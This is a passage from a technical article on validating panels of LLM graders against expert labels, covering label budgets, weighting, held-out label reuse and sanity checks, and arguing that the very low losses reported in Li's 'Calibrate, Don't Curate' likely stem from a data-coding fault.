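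A budget of 200 labels is also too small to support many separate results. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help that users didn't ask for, had 258 human-rated items, but only about four for each combination of model and situation. The study therefore reported no kappa for individual models and claimed only that its grader was good enough for comparing average pass rates. A team that can choose which items to label should collect more human ratings on the kinds of item where the grader predicts them poorly, which *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows is more efficient. The team then needs to use the sampling weights to get a fair average.

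With 1,000 labels, fitting weights becomes worthwhile. The 500 labels in the middle row include about 100 failures, enough to estimate separate weights for each grader's "fail" and "pass" or to fit a penalised regression. The team can divide the 500 labels in the 1:2:1 ratio that Zhu and colleagues suggest, or use cross-validation. It can then use the 400 held-out labels to check whether the fitted weights beat equal ones. That is nearly as many as the 440 needed in the earlier example to confirm a three-point gain. If the fitted weights aren't clearly better, the team should go back to equal ones.

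### Checks on the finished panel

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Compare the panel with equal weights | It wins by no more than chance |
| Compare it with one constant answer | Its accuracy is hardly higher |
| Count the errors in each class | It misses most of the rarer class |
| Refit the weights on resampled labels | The order or signs of the weights keep changing |
| Rerun the whole pipeline on resampled labels | Accuracy drops on the answers left out |
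| Swap the order of the answers | More verdicts change than in a plain rerun |
| Shuffle the labels among the answers | The panel still predicts them well |
| Reverse the label codes | Accuracy or loss changes |

If the weighted panel and an equal vote differ on 10 of 100 held-out answers, the panel would be right on at least 8 of those 10 by chance 5.5% of the time, and on at least 9 about 1% of the time.

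The medicine panel's accuracy is 88%, but passing every answer would score 81%. Passing all 52 answers would be right on 42 of them, and the panel is right on 46. The two differ only on the 12 answers the panel failed, where the panel was right on 8 and wrong on 4, a difference well within chance. The panel's value is clear only when good and bad answers are counted separately. It fails 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones.

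*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes graders that did much worse on the rarer class. The graders checked BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Native speakers rejected the intended label for 5.5% of the pairs, so a grader that accepted every label would be right 94.5% of the time. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs. Models that had to choose a sentence from each pair found between 9% and 20% of the bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47%.

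Refitting the weights on bootstrap resamples of the labels shows whether the labels can support them. In the earlier example, the best of five graders matched the pharmacist on 51 of 60 answers and the next best on 48. If the graders' errors are independent, a different grader will come top in about a third of resamples.

A bootstrap that keeps the chosen graders and weights fixed gives an interval that is too narrow, because it ignores the luck involved in choosing them. The team should repeat every step that used labels, including the choice of prompt examples, and test each resulting panel on the answers missing from that resample (about 37%, or 22 of 60). For example, if the pipeline picks the highest-scoring of five equally good graders, its score of 86% on the full set would fall to about 80% on the missing answers. Because a resample contains some answers more than once, a pipeline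 that uses cross-validation has to put all copies of an answer in the same fold, or it will test the model on answers it was trained on.

For paired answers, each grader should see both orders. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A grader that always prefers the first answer scores 50% when the order is random and zero under this rule. Ba and colleagues ran five graders on every item in both orders with three rubrics, including one that rejects any answer with a material error. For pass-or-fail graders, the team can swap the order in which the prompt lists the two verdicts.

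The last two checks can reveal mistakes in the data. If the team swaps the codes for "pass" and "fail" everywhere, each predicted probability *p* should become 1 − *p*, and nothing else should change. Shuffling the real labels among the answers should destroy the panel's ability to predict them. The usual measure of this ability is the log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the panel gave to the correct label. When 20% of answers fail, a panel that gives every answer a 20% chance of failing has a log loss of 0.50. A much lower loss after shuffling would mean there is a mistake in the labels or the code.

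### How held-out labels wear out

Held-out labels give an unbiased estimate of a panel's accuracy only until the team uses the results to choose or change the panel. Suppose a team has 100 held-out labels and ten equally accurate versions of its panel, and any two versions give different verdicts on 10% of answers. The version with the best score will look, on average, about 3.4 percentage points more accurate than it is. With 400 labels, the excess is about 1.7 points. The bias is the same whether the team compares the versions in one afternoon or over a year.

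If the team lists all ten versions in advance, it can allow for choosing among them by using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, which makes the intervals about 43% wider. But teams usually decide what to try next after seeing the last score. Even if they learned only whether each version was better or worse, the ten versions they tried could come from a set of 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 possible panels. Intervals that allow for all of them are about twice as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. Teams that see exact scores have more information to act on, so the number of possible panels is even larger.

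A comparison of methods can have this problem even if it never fits anything to the held-out labels. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of converting a grader's scores into human ones, holding out 30% of the data and scoring every method on it. This tests each method fairly but slightly overstates the best one's lead, because the same items were used to identify it. The effect is probably small in their study, which covered more than 62,000 judgments, but it would be much larger with 52 judgments.

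A simple practice is to log every look at the held-out labels and divide them into sealed batches, as in the plan for 1,000 labels. Once the team has changed the panel in response to a batch, it can move that batch to the fitting labels and use the next one to compute the published figure.

### When the graders or the answers change

An expert label describes an answer, so it remains correct when the team changes a grader, but the grader's measured agreement with the labels goes out of date. When Zhu and colleagues asked four graders for a single letter instead of a structured reply, 33% of the graders' verdicts on LLMBar changed. The team should therefore treat any new model version or prompt as a new grader and run it on the labelled answers again. It needs fresh labels only if it used the old ones to choose or write the new version. *ProactBench* compared GPT-5.4's grading with human ratings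 and lists the lack of a similar check on its other graders as a limitation.

A new assistant is a bigger problem, because the old answers no longer represent those the panel will grade. The new assistant may make mistakes that the graders can't detect, or write in a style that they wrongly reject. A small audit can reveal only large changes. On the 52 labels, the panel's failure rate was 3.8 points higher than the pharmacist's. An audit of 30 new answers would estimate this gap for the new assistant with a standard error of about 6 points. To detect a gap of 5 points, the team would need about 180 labels.

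If the assistant stays the same but users ask about different topics, the team may be able to reweight its old labels to match the new mix. This works only if the team has enough labels on each topic and the graders behave as before within each one. If only the failure rate changes, sensitivity and specificity carry over, but the team has to recalculate kappa and the share of "fail" verdicts that are right. For an entirely new task, the team should start again. Subasic and colleagues found that the dataset influenced the success of calibration more than any other factor they examined.

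### Li's case for keeping every grader

Teams with many graders often keep only the few that agree best with the experts. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that this is a mistake when the goal is a reliable probability and not just a verdict. A grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse its votes. When weak graders disagree with strong ones, the item may be hard, and the panel should be less confident.

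Li tested this on JudgeBench, RewardBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2 (a harder successor to RewardBench), with between 38 and 174 graders on each. Half of the labelled pairs set log-odds weights for the graders and fitted a curve with three parameters, called beta calibration, that turned the weighted vote into a probability. The other half measured the log loss. These are the averages over 100 random splits:

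| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All graders | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Five most accurate | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

The full panel also beat the three most accurate graders on every benchmark, and the ten most accurate on all but LLMBar. On JudgeBench, it beat a panel with one grader from each model family. Li concludes that teams should use their labels to calibrate the whole panel and not drop graders for low accuracy alone. Li makes exceptions, such as for graders that often give unreadable verdicts or are reliably worse than chance.

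### Losses that are too low

All of these losses are implausibly small. When a panel picks the wrong answer, it has given the right one a probability of 50% or less, so its loss on that pair is at least ln 2 = 0.693. An average loss of 0.016 therefore allows errors on at most 2.3% of pairs, or about 1.2% if the probabilities are well calibrated. But the 32 graders that come with JudgeBench are 54% to 84% accurate, and the majority vote of Li's full panel is right on 70.4% of pairs. On LLMBar, where Li reports a loss of 0.012, Zhu and colleagues' fitted panels had a loss of 0.557 and were 72% accurate. Zhu and colleagues used 7 graders and Li used 53, but that can hardly explain a 46-fold difference in loss.

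The accuracy figures are even stranger. Li passed the share of graders that voted for an answer on JudgeBench through the calibration curve, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 100%. Because the curve uses no other information about the pair, it can change a verdict only by moving the share of votes needed to win. For one such cut-off to get every pair right, every pair with one label would need a higher share than every pair with the other. Li also reports that calibration barely changed the ranking of the weighted scores, and takes this as a sign that it didn't change the underlying decisions. But accuracy can't rise that much unless nearly 30% of the decisions change.

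One possible explanation for these results is that the data record whether each grader was correct (1) or incorrect (0), not which of the two answers it chose. The reference label for every pair would then be 1, so a calibration curve could simply learn to predict 1 every time and be right on 100% of new pairs, however bad the graders were.

Li's description of the data is compatible with this. Li says that the order of the answers was random for the added graders and that a verdict was "scored as correct" when it matched the right side. Random order doesn't help if the file then stores only the score. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such a file on its *JudgeBench* page, with verdicts from 19 graders on the same 350 pairs, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

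The strongest evidence is in Li's comparison of calibration methods. Li keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so the lowest possible log loss is 0.001. Stacking, isotonic regression and beta calibration without its usual penalty reached that floor on all four benchmarks. Li dismisses these results as memorisation of the calibration labels, but memorised labels don't help on new pairs, and beta calibration has only three parameters, too few to memorise hundreds of mixed labels. Li also reports that the rank correlation between the scores before and after calibration was undefined for isotonic regression and unpenalised beta calibration, which happens when every pair gets the same probability. A single probability can reach the floor only if every pair has the same label, even if Li measured the loss on the calibration pairs.

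On this reading, the small losses in Li's main results come mostly from the penalty, which stops the curve from predicting 1 with full confidence. Consistent with this, the loss is 0.001 without the penalty, 0.006 to 0.016 with the light penalty Li used, and 0.043 to 0.087 with a heavier one. The full panel's advantage over the top five may then reflect how the penalty acts on the two sets of scores rather than the information the extra graders add.

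Another result looks like a software artifact. On JudgeBench, Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept, left the loss at 1.230 with anywhere from 20 to 150 labels. Temperature scaling, which fits only the slope, reduced it to about 0.55. Platt scaling with an intercept of zero is the same as temperature scaling, so it should not do so much worse. Common logistic regression programs stop with an error if all the labels are the same, and code that then kept the original scores would produce this result.

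This explanation is inferred from published figures, and a different fault could be responsible. The paper does not link to its code, and there appears to be no later version or published reply. Zhu et al. and Subasic et al. both cite the study without questioning its numbers.

Li's check on the labels would not have caught this problem. It replaced the true labels with random ones, and the loss rose to between 0.70 and 0.75, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. Random labels are a mix of zeros and ones, so replacing the labels removed the fault. Shuffling the existing labels would have been a better test, because a column of ones looks the same after shuffling and the loss would have stayed near 0.01. Anyone with the data could also reverse every verdict and label in a random half of the pairs and rerun the analysis. If the original labels were properly mixed, the results should hardly change.

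### What is left of the argument

Li's results before calibration are probably sound, because a log-odds vote treats the two answers symmetrically and so has the same accuracy under either coding. These results favour selecting the best graders over using the whole panel. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate graders got 80.3% of pairs right, compared with 73.9% for all 38. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6%. The full JudgeBench panel also had a log loss of 1.22, worse than always predicting 50%, probably because adding up the votes of graders that make the same mistakes made its predictions far too confident.

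The theoretical part of the argument also holds. An ideal calibrator knows exactly how likely each label is for every pattern of verdicts. Adding a grader can't raise its expected loss, because it can ignore the new verdicts. Li states this for graders with independent errors, but the proof doesn't use that assumption, so it also covers correlated errors.

When a calibrator has to be learned from labels, adding a grader can make it less accurate, because the same labels are spread over more verdict patterns. On SummEval, Zhu and colleagues' table of patterns had an error of 0.059 with all seven graders, but 0.045 with a subset chosen on separate labels. With simpler methods such as stacking, keeping all seven graders worked as well as choosing a subset, to within 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Those experiments included every pair in both orders, so their labels were balanced. The results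 support a modest version of Li's advice, that a team with a few reasonable graders and a simple way of combining them has little to gain from using scarce labels to decide which graders to drop.
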